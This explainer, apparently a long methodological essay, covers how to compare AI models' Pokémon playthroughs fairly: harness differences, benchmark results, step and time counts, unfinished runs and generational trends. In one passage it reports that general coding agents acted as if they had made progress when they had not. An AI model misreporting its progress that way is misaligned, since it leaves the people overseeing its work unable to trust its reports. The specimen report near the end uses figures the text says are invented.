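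The harness may not have stayed the same for both models either. By mid-2025, Zhang's harness let a model write its own tools and run code, according to the PokéAgent paper by Karten and colleagues. Two models that start with identical software can therefore end up with very different tools. It is fair to credit a model for tools it wrote, but a low turn count could then reflect either good decisions during play or a good tool written early in the run.

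### Five models on the way to Emerald's first gym

Karten and colleagues set up the PokéAgent Challenge, which ran in the second half of 2025, partly because the public streams were impossible to compare. Their March 2026 paper describes a fixed course through *Emerald*, from Littleroot Town to a win over Roxanne, the first gym leader. The course has 15 equally weighted milestones, so an agent that stops after 12 scores 80%. Agents that reach all 15 are ranked by time, and the number of actions breaks ties. Each action can contain several button presses.

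A milestone needs an exact trigger, or two operators will record it at different moments. *ASH* (2026), a study of an agent that learns from internet videos, also uses *Emerald* and defines such triggers. For example, the player reaches the Route 103 milestone on first entering the route, and completes the rival battle milestone there only by winning.

The PokéAgent environment gives agents the screen image and a little data about their team, such as species, levels and remaining health. It doesn't give them the items they carry, the state of puzzles, or the positions of moving obstacles.

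The game also keeps running while the model generates a reply, whereas the three main streams freeze the emulator. A reply that takes ten seconds arrives about 600 frames after the picture it responds to, and by then a character who was out of the way may be blocking the path.

The organisers also built their own harness and ran five leading models on it. A central model planned the route and called on helpers to handle battles, solve gym puzzles and check whether a goal was complete. Another helper used reference maps of the game to work out why the agent was stuck. The organisers left out Pokémon wikis because, when they tried them, the agent sometimes retrieved contradictory advice or tips for a different version of the game.

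| Player | Time to the first badge |
|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | 18 minutes |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, mean | about 2 hours 24 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, fastest run | 6 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, slowest run | 20 hours 45 minutes |

Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest of the five models on average, but it still took about 1.8 times as long as an average person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also reached every milestone, at three to four times the cost of the Gemini models. GPT-5.2 came between the Gemini models and Claude in both time and cost.

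The paper reports each model's mean, fastest and slowest run, but not the number of runs, though Claude must have had at least two. Claude's fastest run took 2.7 times as long as Gemini 3 Flash's mean, so every Flash run was probably faster than every Claude run. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs. With two equally good models, all of one model's runs would be faster than all of the other's a third of the time if each played twice, a tenth of the time if each played three times, and about 3% of the time if each played four times. These probabilities are higher if the two models are chosen as the fastest and slowest of five after seeing the results.

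The gap between a model's fastest and slowest runs is also hard to interpret without the number of runs, because it tends to grow with more runs. A model that played ten times will usually show a wider gap than one that played three times, even if the two are equally consistent.

### First by time, fifth by time

The competition was open to any method, and 22 teams made valid submissions. Six of them reached all 15 milestones, and the table shows four of those six. The paper plots the action counts of the second- and third-placed teams but doesn't give the exact numbers.

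| Team | What played the game | Place by time | Time | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatz | Neural networks trained on *Emerald* | 1 | 40 min 13 s | 1,608 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Neural networks trained on *Emerald* | 2 | 1 h 14 min 43 s | — |
| Anthonys | Language model with a harness | 3 | 1 h 29 min 17 s | — |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a harness | 5 | 2 h 4 min 29 s | 649 |

Heatz took two and a half times as many actions as Deepest but finished in a third of the time, because its actions averaged 1.5 seconds, compared with 11.5 seconds for Deepest. Heatz used a language model to break the course into small goals and write a script for each. It then trained small neural networks to imitate the scripts and improve on them by trial and error. The networks found shorter routes, avoided unnecessary battles and got through menus faster than the scripts had. They also didn't have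 to generate text before every move.

Deepest took the fewest actions and won a special prize for it. Its count was low partly because the harness had a pathfinding tool that worked out a whole walk to a known destination, and the competition counted sending that walk at once as one action. Only a count of button presses or tiles would show whether Deepest also took a shorter route. The ranking by actions is therefore no more neutral than the ranking by time, even though every team used the same definition of an action.

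The ranking also depends on whether time or actions are measured in the organisers' own runs, which used the same harness. Gemini 3 Flash was faster than Gemini 3 Pro but needed more actions. Flash would suit someone who wants the badge soon, while a reader interested in the quality of each decision would look first at Pro. A report that gave only one of the two figures would hide this difference in ranking.

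Deepest's result also gives an idea of how much a harness matters compared with a newer model. The team used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a generation older than the organisers' Gemini 3 Flash, but reached the badge about 20 minutes sooner than the newer model did on average. Its harness included a guidebook with advice for each milestone, such as choosing Mudkip, a water Pokémon with an advantage against Roxanne's rock types. It also showed the model reference pictures of buildings that are hard to tell apart. The comparison isn't quite even, because it sets one competition entry against an average of several runs, and teams had an incentive to submit their best attempt.

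### What happens without a harness

Karten and colleagues report that leading models with no harness scored effectively 0% on the *Emerald* course. The models wandered, repeated moves that had failed and got stuck in conversations. General coding agents, which are harnesses for writing software, also did poorly. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI could access the game through a standard set of tools, but they lost track of what they had done and acted as if they had made progress when they hadn't. *ASH* reports a similar failure for a general-purpose Qwen model, which stopped making progress in *Emerald* within the first few minutes.

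These results show that the models of the time needed help, but not how much help later models will need. In the later *Continual Harness* experiments, Gemini 3 Pro typically reached nearly all of a longer list of *Emerald* milestones even on the bare harness. The game paused while the model thought in those experiments, which may account for part of the difference. Even a bare harness also does more than a plain request to a model, since it carries at least some history forward.

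Newer models have also done better on general-purpose software. Fujinuma and colleagues ran every model in their test on OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with no harness designed for Pokémon. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all won the first badge in *Blue*, while Kimi K3 got stuck at the Pokédex, the eighth of 13 milestones. The models, the game and the harness all differ from those in the PokéAgent paper, so the comparison can't show which change mattered most. But by mid-2026 a coding agent could evidently be enough to get through the opening of the game.

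A shared harness is most informative when it gives models just enough help for their scores to differ. If every model scores near zero or every model finishes, the results are of little use for ranking them.

### Milestone scores on a small budget

A test can stop each run at a fixed budget and count the milestones reached, which costs far less than waiting for every model to finish. *Orak*, a benchmark that covers a dozen video games, scores *Pokémon Red* on twelve story milestones. Researchers can score a model this way even if it never gets near the Champion.

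Milestone scores are coarse. With twelve equally weighted milestones, each is worth about eight percentage points, and two models stuck at the same obstacle get the same score even if one reached it in half the steps. Recording when each model reached each milestone recovers much of that information with no extra effort. Milestones also differ in difficulty. Fetching a parcel from the next town and getting through Silph Co. may each add one point, although Claude Opus 4.5 needed more than 50,000 steps to get through Silph Co.

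### What a shared harness leaves unsolved

Running every model on the same harness removes one difference, but the harness may still suit some models better than others. Karten and colleagues noticed that model families went wrong in different ways. Claude models followed false information for long periods once it entered their context. Gemini models switched back and forth between conflicting goals, and GPT models persisted with poor plans for hours or days. A helper that checks whether a goal is complete probably helps a model that relies on its own false notes more than one that switches between conflicting goals.

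A harness may also favour one company's models if its engineers test mainly on them, because they will tend to fix the faults that appear with those models. Google DeepMind helped to fund the PokéAgent Challenge, one of the paper's authors works there, and the organisers gave participants credits for Gemini. None of this shows that the harness favoured Gemini. The paper includes code that others can use to check, and they could also rerun the comparison on a harness developed with Claude to see whether the models rank in the same order.

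Harness features that help a strong model can confuse a weak one. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on harnesses that rewrite themselves, gives an example from programming. Gemini 3 Pro solved 77.4% of the tasks in a well-known coding test with a system that let models create their own tools while they worked, but GPT-5-Nano's score fell by 68% when it tried to create its own tools. The paper takes Gemini 3 Flash-Lite's poor results in *Continual Harness* as a sign that Pokémon agents also need a minimum level of ability before such a system helps.

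One response is to give every model the same blank harness and have each one build the rest. Karten and colleagues report that models using harnesses built this way reached the early and middle milestones of *Red* and *Emerald* about as efficiently as with one made by hand. This approach takes most of the engineer's preferences out of the comparison, but it means the test measures both how well a model plays and how well it writes software for itself.

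Another option is to run each model on two harnesses, one minimal and one elaborate. If the models rank in the same order on both, the choice of harness probably didn't determine the ranking. If the order flips, neither model is better in general, and the report should give both rankings.

The ranking of models can also depend on the game. Fujinuma and colleagues tested this with Tuxemon, an open-source game similar to Pokémon that models have probably read much less about. In this part of the study, instead of playing from the screen, each model edited a recorded list of button presses that reached the first gym, replayed it and saw how many frames it now took. Kimi K3 cut the *Blue* recording by 24.4%, the most of any model, but made no improvement on Tuxemon. Inkling-Small came last on *Blue* but third on Tuxemon. The best improvement on Tuxemon, by GLM 5.3, was only 5.9%, and four of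 the eleven models never produced a list that reached the gym.

The authors suspect that familiarity with Pokémon explains part of this. Chance may also have contributed, because the gaps between models on Tuxemon were small and a single good idea can decide the order. On *Blue*, most of Kimi K3's gain came from one change that avoided losing the whole team in the first gym. Kimi K3 was the best model at editing a recording of *Blue*, but in the part of the study where it had to play from the screen, it didn't reach the first gym.

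Performance in an early stretch may also be a poor predictor of performance over a full game. At the human record pace for *Red* and *Blue*, a test that stops at the first badge covers about a ninth of the game. It leaves out boulder puzzles, the Elite Four and the two buildings that took most of Claude Opus 4.5's steps, and it ends before mistakes can build up in a model's notes over weeks of play.

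Operators could test some of these obstacles without a full run by starting from a saved game just outside Silph Co. or Victory Road. Every model would then face the hard part with the same team. But it would have no notes from its own earlier play, and keeping good notes is one of the skills that a long run tests, so these shorter tests can supplement full runs but can't replace them.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

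The operator should first settle on a harness and keep it unchanged across all runs, and should publish the code, the instructions to the model, the exact model version and its settings, including how much it may reason before each move. Deepest's harness, for example, allowed 512 tokens of reasoning for routine moves and 2,048 for difficult ones, and a different limit could have changed both its speed and its play. If the operator fixes a fault halfway through, every model has to start again on the new version. The operator should also delete any tools and notes that a model wrote in one run before starting the next, unless the test is meant to measure learning across runs.

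Evaluators should next fix the milestones, the end point and the budget before anyone sees a result. Software can record milestones without relying on the operator's judgement. For full games of the fan-made *Pokémon Prism* and *Pokémon Brown*, *GameBoyWorlds* recognises each of the eight badges by the message that appears when the player receives it, and the end of the game by the message for the new champion. Every run also begins directly after the introduction. All models should use the same first Pokémon, or the report should list the choice for each run.

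Operators should choose the budget as carefully as the milestones. In their work with recorded button presses, Fujinuma and colleagues found that the starting recording and the number of replays affected the result more than the choice of model did. During live play, a limit in hours favours models that answer quickly, so it suits operators who want to know which model reaches a milestone first. A limit in actions favours models that think for a long time before each one, and is better for finding out which model makes better decisions. The limit should be high enough for most runs to finish.

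The operator should then repeat the runs. Six per model are enough to detect a twofold difference under the moderate spread assumed in the previous section, and smaller differences need more. Alternating between models is better than finishing all runs of one before starting the other, because if a provider's servers are busy for a week, the delays affect both models' times. The operator should also decide in advance how to handle crashes, for example by resuming from the last save and subtracting the downtime.

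A comparison should define a step and report steps, hours and tokens for every run. It should give hours both with and without downtime, and count new input, cached input and output tokens separately. Button presses are worth adding when models can send several at once, because they show whether a low step count comes from a better route or from more presses per reply. A median with all the individual results is more informative than a mean with a range.

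Comparisons should include runs that didn't finish, because leaving them out makes a model look better the more often it fails. Researchers can list a run that stopped at a 24-hour limit as "over 24 hours", and the median is still exact as long as more than half the runs finish. They should also report how far each unfinished run got and why it stopped, since a run that used up its budget is evidence about the model, but one that ended because the operator's internet connection failed is not.

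### A specimen report

The models and figures in this example are invented. The test covers *Emerald* from the end of the introduction to the first badge, on version 1.0 of a public harness. The game pauses while the model generates a reply. Both models start with Mudkip and can send up to ten button presses per reply. A step is one reply with at least one button press. The operator planned six runs per model, each limited to 24 hours. The runs alternated between the models, and the operator reports all twelve.

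| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs finished | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Hours for each run, without downtime | 3.1, 3.4, 4.0, 4.6, 5.2, 7.9 | 5.8, 7.5, 9.6, 14.2, over 24, over 24 |
| Median hours | 4.3 | 11.9 |
| Median steps | 1,900 | 2,600 |
| Median button presses | 7,600 | 7,800 |
| Median new input tokens | 8 million | 11 million |
| Median cached input tokens | 30 million | 41 million |
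| Median output tokens | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |
| Downtime over all runs | 1.5 hours | 2.0 hours |
| Unfinished runs | None | Both reached the time limit in the forest before the gym |

Model B's median time is 2.8 times Model A's. If the operator had left out the two unfinished runs, Model B's median would have been 8.6 hours and the ratio 2.0. Model B's median step count is 1.4 times Model A's, and their median button presses are nearly equal. So in a typical run, the two models pressed about the same number of buttons, but Model B sent fewer per step and took longer to produce each reply.

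The unfinished runs can still be included in a statistical test that uses only the order of the runs from fastest to slowest. Pairing each of Model A's six runs with each of Model B's gives 36 pairs, and Model A was faster in 34 of them. Two equally good models would produce a result at least this lopsided less than 1% of the time. The operator can therefore claim that Model A reaches the first badge sooner on this harness. Claims about the whole of *Emerald* or another harness would require separate runs.

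## What trend the figures show

The newer model needed fewer steps than the older one in every pair of runs that can reasonably be compared, but the size of the reduction is much less certain. A reasonable comparison needs two models from the same family playing the same game, because the three main streams use different harnesses and count steps differently. Four pairs with usable counts meet that condition, and in each, something besides the model changed or may have changed.

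### Ratios between generations

| Models | Game | Steps fell by a factor of | Hours fell by a factor of | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 to GPT-5 | Red, whole game | 2.8 | just over 2 | Not reported |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 03-25 to 05-06 version | Blue, whole game | 2.9 | 2.0 | Harness |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal, whole game | 5 to 7 (projected) | 3 to 4 (projected) | Tools the models wrote; more downtime for 3 Pro |
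| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | Red, as far as Victory Road | about 7 | — | Possibly the harness |

TweakTown attributes GPT-5's gain over o3 to fewer hallucinations, better spatial skills and better planning, but nobody seems to have tested these explanations. Tactics may also have contributed. According to TechRadar, GPT-5 trained one Pokémon to a high level and neglected the other five. This saves a lot of training, so if o3 spread its effort more evenly, some of the gap comes from that difference in tactics.

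Joel Zhang writes on his *Gemini Plays Pokemon* page that he started Gemini's second run through *Blue* to test all the improvements he had made during the first. The run therefore partly tested the harness, though it also used a newer version of the model. The factor of 2.9 is slightly too low because the step counter missed the first two days of the first run. Using the estimated total of 113,000 actions for that run raises the factor to 3.1.

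The *Crystal* figures depend on a projection because Gemini 2.5 Pro had only four badges when Gemini 3 Pro won their race. Quantum Zeitgeist puts the gain at between "at least twice" and eight times. The lower figure is safe, assuming the 42,108 turns AIgazine reports were Gemini 2.5 Pro's count at the end of the race. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have had to win twelve more badges and beat Red in about 6,200 turns to finish in less than twice Gemini 3 Pro's 24,178. That is roughly 500 turns per badge, whereas Gemini 3 Pro averaged about 1,500.

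Gemini 3 Pro also fit more button presses into some of its turns. When the harness did not accept complex button sequences, the model wrote a tool called "press_sequence" that could enter them in a single turn.

Claude Opus 4.6 made the largest measured gain, reaching Victory Road in about 30,000 steps. The figures in *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* show that Opus 4.5 took between 199,000 and 230,000 steps to get there, or 6.6 to 7.7 times as many. Most of the difference comes from Silph Co. and the mansion on Cinnabar Island. If Opus 4.5 had used no steps in either place, the factor would have been only 1.2 to 2.3. Still, with the moderate spread assumed earlier, two equally good models would rarely differ by more than a factor of three, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

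The step counts for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 don't give a usable ratio, because Opus 4.7 could send longer button sequences in one step. The commenter who raised this problem added that earlier models might not have benefited from sending longer sequences and might have made more mistakes.

Badge counts can miss a gain entirely. Claude Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 all got no further in the story of *Red* than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had, but *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* notes that they got faster at reaching the point where they became stuck. A chart of the steps each model took to reach the last milestone they shared would show some of that progress.

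### The 76-day halving time

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, 113 days later. If steps fall at a constant rate, the time they take to halve is:

**halving time = days between releases × ln 2 ÷ ln(older model's steps ÷ newer model's steps)**

For these two models, the halving time for steps is 113 × 0.693 ÷ 1.033, or 76 days. At that rate, a model released a year after GPT-5 would finish *Red* in about 230 steps. Even if it matched the human record time of 1 hour and 44 minutes, each step would have to cover 27 seconds of nearly perfect play.

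A constant rate fits any two points exactly, so two runs are not enough to tell whether the rate is constant. They are also too few to distinguish progress from luck. Assuming the same moderate spread, the true ratio is between 0.9 and 8.5, so the halving time could be as short as 37 days, or steps might not be falling at all.

More runs would help, but the estimate would still be imprecise. If each model had played six times and the typical ratio were still 2.8, the 95% range for the halving time would run from 53 to 135 days. Over the next year, that range would predict anything from a sixfold to a hundredfold drop.

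The choice of measure and models matters just as much. The hours for o3 and GPT-5 halve about every 100 days instead of every 76. Google labels the two versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro with dates 42 days apart, which gives halving times of 27 days for actions and 42 days for hours. Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5, so steps to Victory Road halved roughly every 25 days. These rates can't all describe one trend, and the runs on *Blue* also reflect a better harness.

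News coverage may exaggerate the rate further. GPT-5's run made headlines because it broke a record, and a new model that took longer than o3 would probably have attracted less attention. Ratios collected from press reports will therefore tend to be the large ones.

Forecasters have had mixed success predicting the trend. The forecasting site Metaculus asked when Claude would beat Pokémon. One commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* recalls that the 2025 forecast clearly overestimated the speed of progress. From February 2026, forecasters mostly expected a win in May or June, and Opus 4.7 won in May.

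### Unfinished runs as lower limits

Opus 4.5's 230,000 steps on *Red* came from an unfinished run, and statisticians call such a result censored. A reader who treats it as a completion figure, or leaves it out, will misread the trend.

In December 2025, *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's 106,505 steps for the whole of *Blue* with Opus 4.5's run on *Red*, which was "already at" 48,854. These counts don't show that Opus 4.5 was twice as efficient, because it was still in Silph Co. and had not finished the game. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* later reported that it had reached Victory Road after almost five times as many steps, but still had not finished.

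Leaving out unfinished runs makes weak models look better than they are, because only their luckiest attempts remain. Suppose an operator stops every run at 20,000 steps. An old model finishes one run in five and a new model finishes every run, and both typically take 15,000 steps when they finish. The completed runs alone would show no progress, although the completion rate rose from 20% to 100%. Leaving out unfinished runs would also remove every Claude model before Opus 4.7 from the published results on *Red*.

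An unfinished run can still give a minimum ratio if the other run finished. In the *Crystal* race, Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken 42,108 turns without finishing, so it would have needed more than 1.7 times as many turns as Gemini 3 Pro. The hours give a much weaker limit because both models had played for the same length of time when the race ended. They show only that Gemini 3 Pro was faster.

Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 both stopped in Victory Road without finishing the game, so their runs give no completion ratio. The ratio of their total steps would mostly reflect how long the operator kept each stream going. It is better to compare how many steps each took to get to the last milestone they both reached.

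A long stall can also help set a lower bound on the average wait. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's public run was still stuck about 97,000 actions after it obtained Flash. Assuming the chance of escaping was the same on every action, a stall that long would happen less than 5% of the time if the average wait were under 32,000 actions. This is only a rough guide, because false notes can make escape less likely over time.

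Standard methods for censored data assume that a run's prospects don't affect when it stops. The operator replaced Opus 4.5 because Anthropic had released a new model, which fits that assumption fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's public run ended after its notes had filled with false claims. That run was probably further from finishing than a typical run with the same step count, so a standard method would make the model look better than it was.

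### Changing games breaks the series

OpenAI's models have played *Red*, then *Crystal*, then *FireRed*. GPT-5 took 6,470 steps on *Red*, and GPT-5.1 reportedly took 9,454 on *Crystal*. *Crystal* is a longer game, so the increase doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 was worse.

Dividing by the number of badges still doesn't show whether GPT-5.1 needed more or fewer steps than GPT-5, because the end point of GPT-5.1's run is unknown. GPT-5 averaged 809 steps per badge. If GPT-5.1 won all sixteen badges, it averaged 591, or 27% fewer. If its run ended at the credits, after eight badges, it averaged 1,182, or 46% more.

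Changing games makes sense because models' training data includes so much about the old ones. In *The Brave Wanderer*, qingze credits half of Claude Fable 5's fluency in *FireRed* to memorised walkthroughs. He therefore gave the same model and harness *Pokémon Team Rocket Edition*, a fan-made game whose Chinese translation came out in January 2026. The player starts as a recruit in the villains' organisation and works through four regions.

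An operator who switches to a new game can continue the series by running at least one model on both games. If that model typically takes 8,000 steps on the old game and 12,000 on the new one, the operator can compare its successor's step count on the new game with the 12,000. Multiplying the ratios between successive models' step counts across both games would give a rough long-term trend, provided that progress on one game resembles progress on the other.

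### How much further step counts can fall

A run consists of steps the game requires and steps the model wastes. Early models wasted so many that avoiding one long stall could halve the total. A more efficient model has fewer wasted steps to cut. If half of GPT-5's 6,470 steps were necessary, perfect decisions could at most halve the total, unless each step also accomplished more.

Nobody has established the minimum number of steps needed to finish *Red*, and that minimum depends on how many button presses the harness accepts per reply. It is therefore hard to tell from step counts alone when a model is nearing the minimum, because a harness that accepts more presses can lower it at the same time.

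Completion times could still fall much further. GPT-5 took a week to complete *Red*, about seven times the 25 hours often given for an ordinary playthrough and almost a hundred times the human record. The gap was already smaller when Karten and colleagues tested models on the opening of *Emerald*, where Gemini 3 Flash took 1.8 times as long as an average person.

Later gains are therefore more likely to show up in speed. If GPT-5.1's reported figures for *Crystal* are right, it averaged 41 seconds per step, compared with about 93 for GPT-5 on *Red*. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes GPT-5.1's 108-hour run as taking only about three times as long as a human player would. Cost can also keep falling after the number of steps has levelled off, if a model uses fewer tokens per step or the price per token drops.

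Operators can also use a better model to finish a game with a simpler harness. Zhang had Gemini finish *Blue* again with less and less help. *I replicated the vision-only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* quotes Anthropic's claim that earlier Claude models needed a complex helper harness, whereas Fable 5 finished *FireRed* with vision alone. The same post cites VideoGameBench, a test in which models see raw screenshots and press buttons in real time. The best models on that test had completed 0.48% of the games, and none had exceeded 0.9% on *Crystal*. Fable 5's run isn't directly comparable, but it suggests a large improvement that no published step count reflects.

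Removing a map or a route-planning helper from the harness can raise the step count even when the new model is better. Step counts that stay flat as harnesses get simpler could therefore mean substantial progress.

### Better models or better harnesses

Developers and some observers see the figures as evidence that models have become better at long tasks. David Hershey told Engadget that he wanted to see how Claude handles work over a very long period. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* describes GPT-5 as more proactive than earlier models at finishing ambitious programming tasks without waiting for approval. *On getting unstuck*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that new tools helped Claude win but gives much of the credit to steady gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision.

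Julian Bradshaw argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025) that the Claude and Gemini streams were not a rigorous benchmark, because the models played under different conditions and outsiders couldn't compare the two sets of instructions or most of the code. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon*, which Bradshaw edited, said in December 2025 that greater intelligence was not the only way to improve results, and perhaps not the most effective way at the time.

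The events of 2025 support much of that argument. Five Claude models in a row got stuck in the same part of *Red* on a fairly simple harness, while Gemini and GPT models finished whole games with more help. That help included a map and instructions to explore almost everything first, so the model always had a nearly complete map to plan from. Karten and colleagues, who include Zhang, attribute Gemini's completed games to a person repeatedly refining the harness. OpenAI's test on ARC-AGI-3 also shows that changing only the harness settings can nearly triple a model's score.

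The *Crystal* race is the best evidence that the models themselves improved, because both models began with the same harness. Gemini 3 Pro also noticed things that were missing from the harness's data. In the eighth gym, the data from the console's memory left out boulders that had already fallen, but the model saw them in the screenshot and escaped from a loop.

Claude's progress from Opus 4.5 onward is evidence of the same trend, since Hershey gave the model relatively little help. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* calls his stream the best test of underlying progress for this reason. But Hershey changed even this harness before Opus 4.5 got through the Rocket Hideout, where earlier models had been stuck for months. He removed many tailored instructions, made the harness label the spinning tiles as obstructions, and made it wait for the trainer to stop spinning before taking a screenshot.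 The last two changes made the hideout easier, though still far from trivial.

Harness work therefore probably explains much of Gemini's lead over Claude in 2025 and a good part of the improvement between its two *Blue* runs. Better models probably explain most of the gain on *Crystal* and most of Claude's progress since Opus 4.5.

Separating the effects of the model and the harness more precisely would require running both models on both the old and new harnesses. If the newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had needed 60,000 actions for *Blue* on the old harness, for example, the model would account for a factor of 1.8 and the harness for a factor of 1.6, which multiply to the observed 2.9. Running the old model on the new harness would show whether the harness helps both versions equally.

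Even a gain that comes entirely from the model may reflect a narrower improvement than getting better at long tasks. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, models using the simpler harnesses were limited mainly by how well they could see pixelated graphics, and Opus 4.7's vision had only reached the level Gemini's had a year earlier. One commenter wondered whether Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 on Pokémon after the publicity. Another replied that the company would have done so sooner, and that the improvement looked similar in kind to earlier ones.
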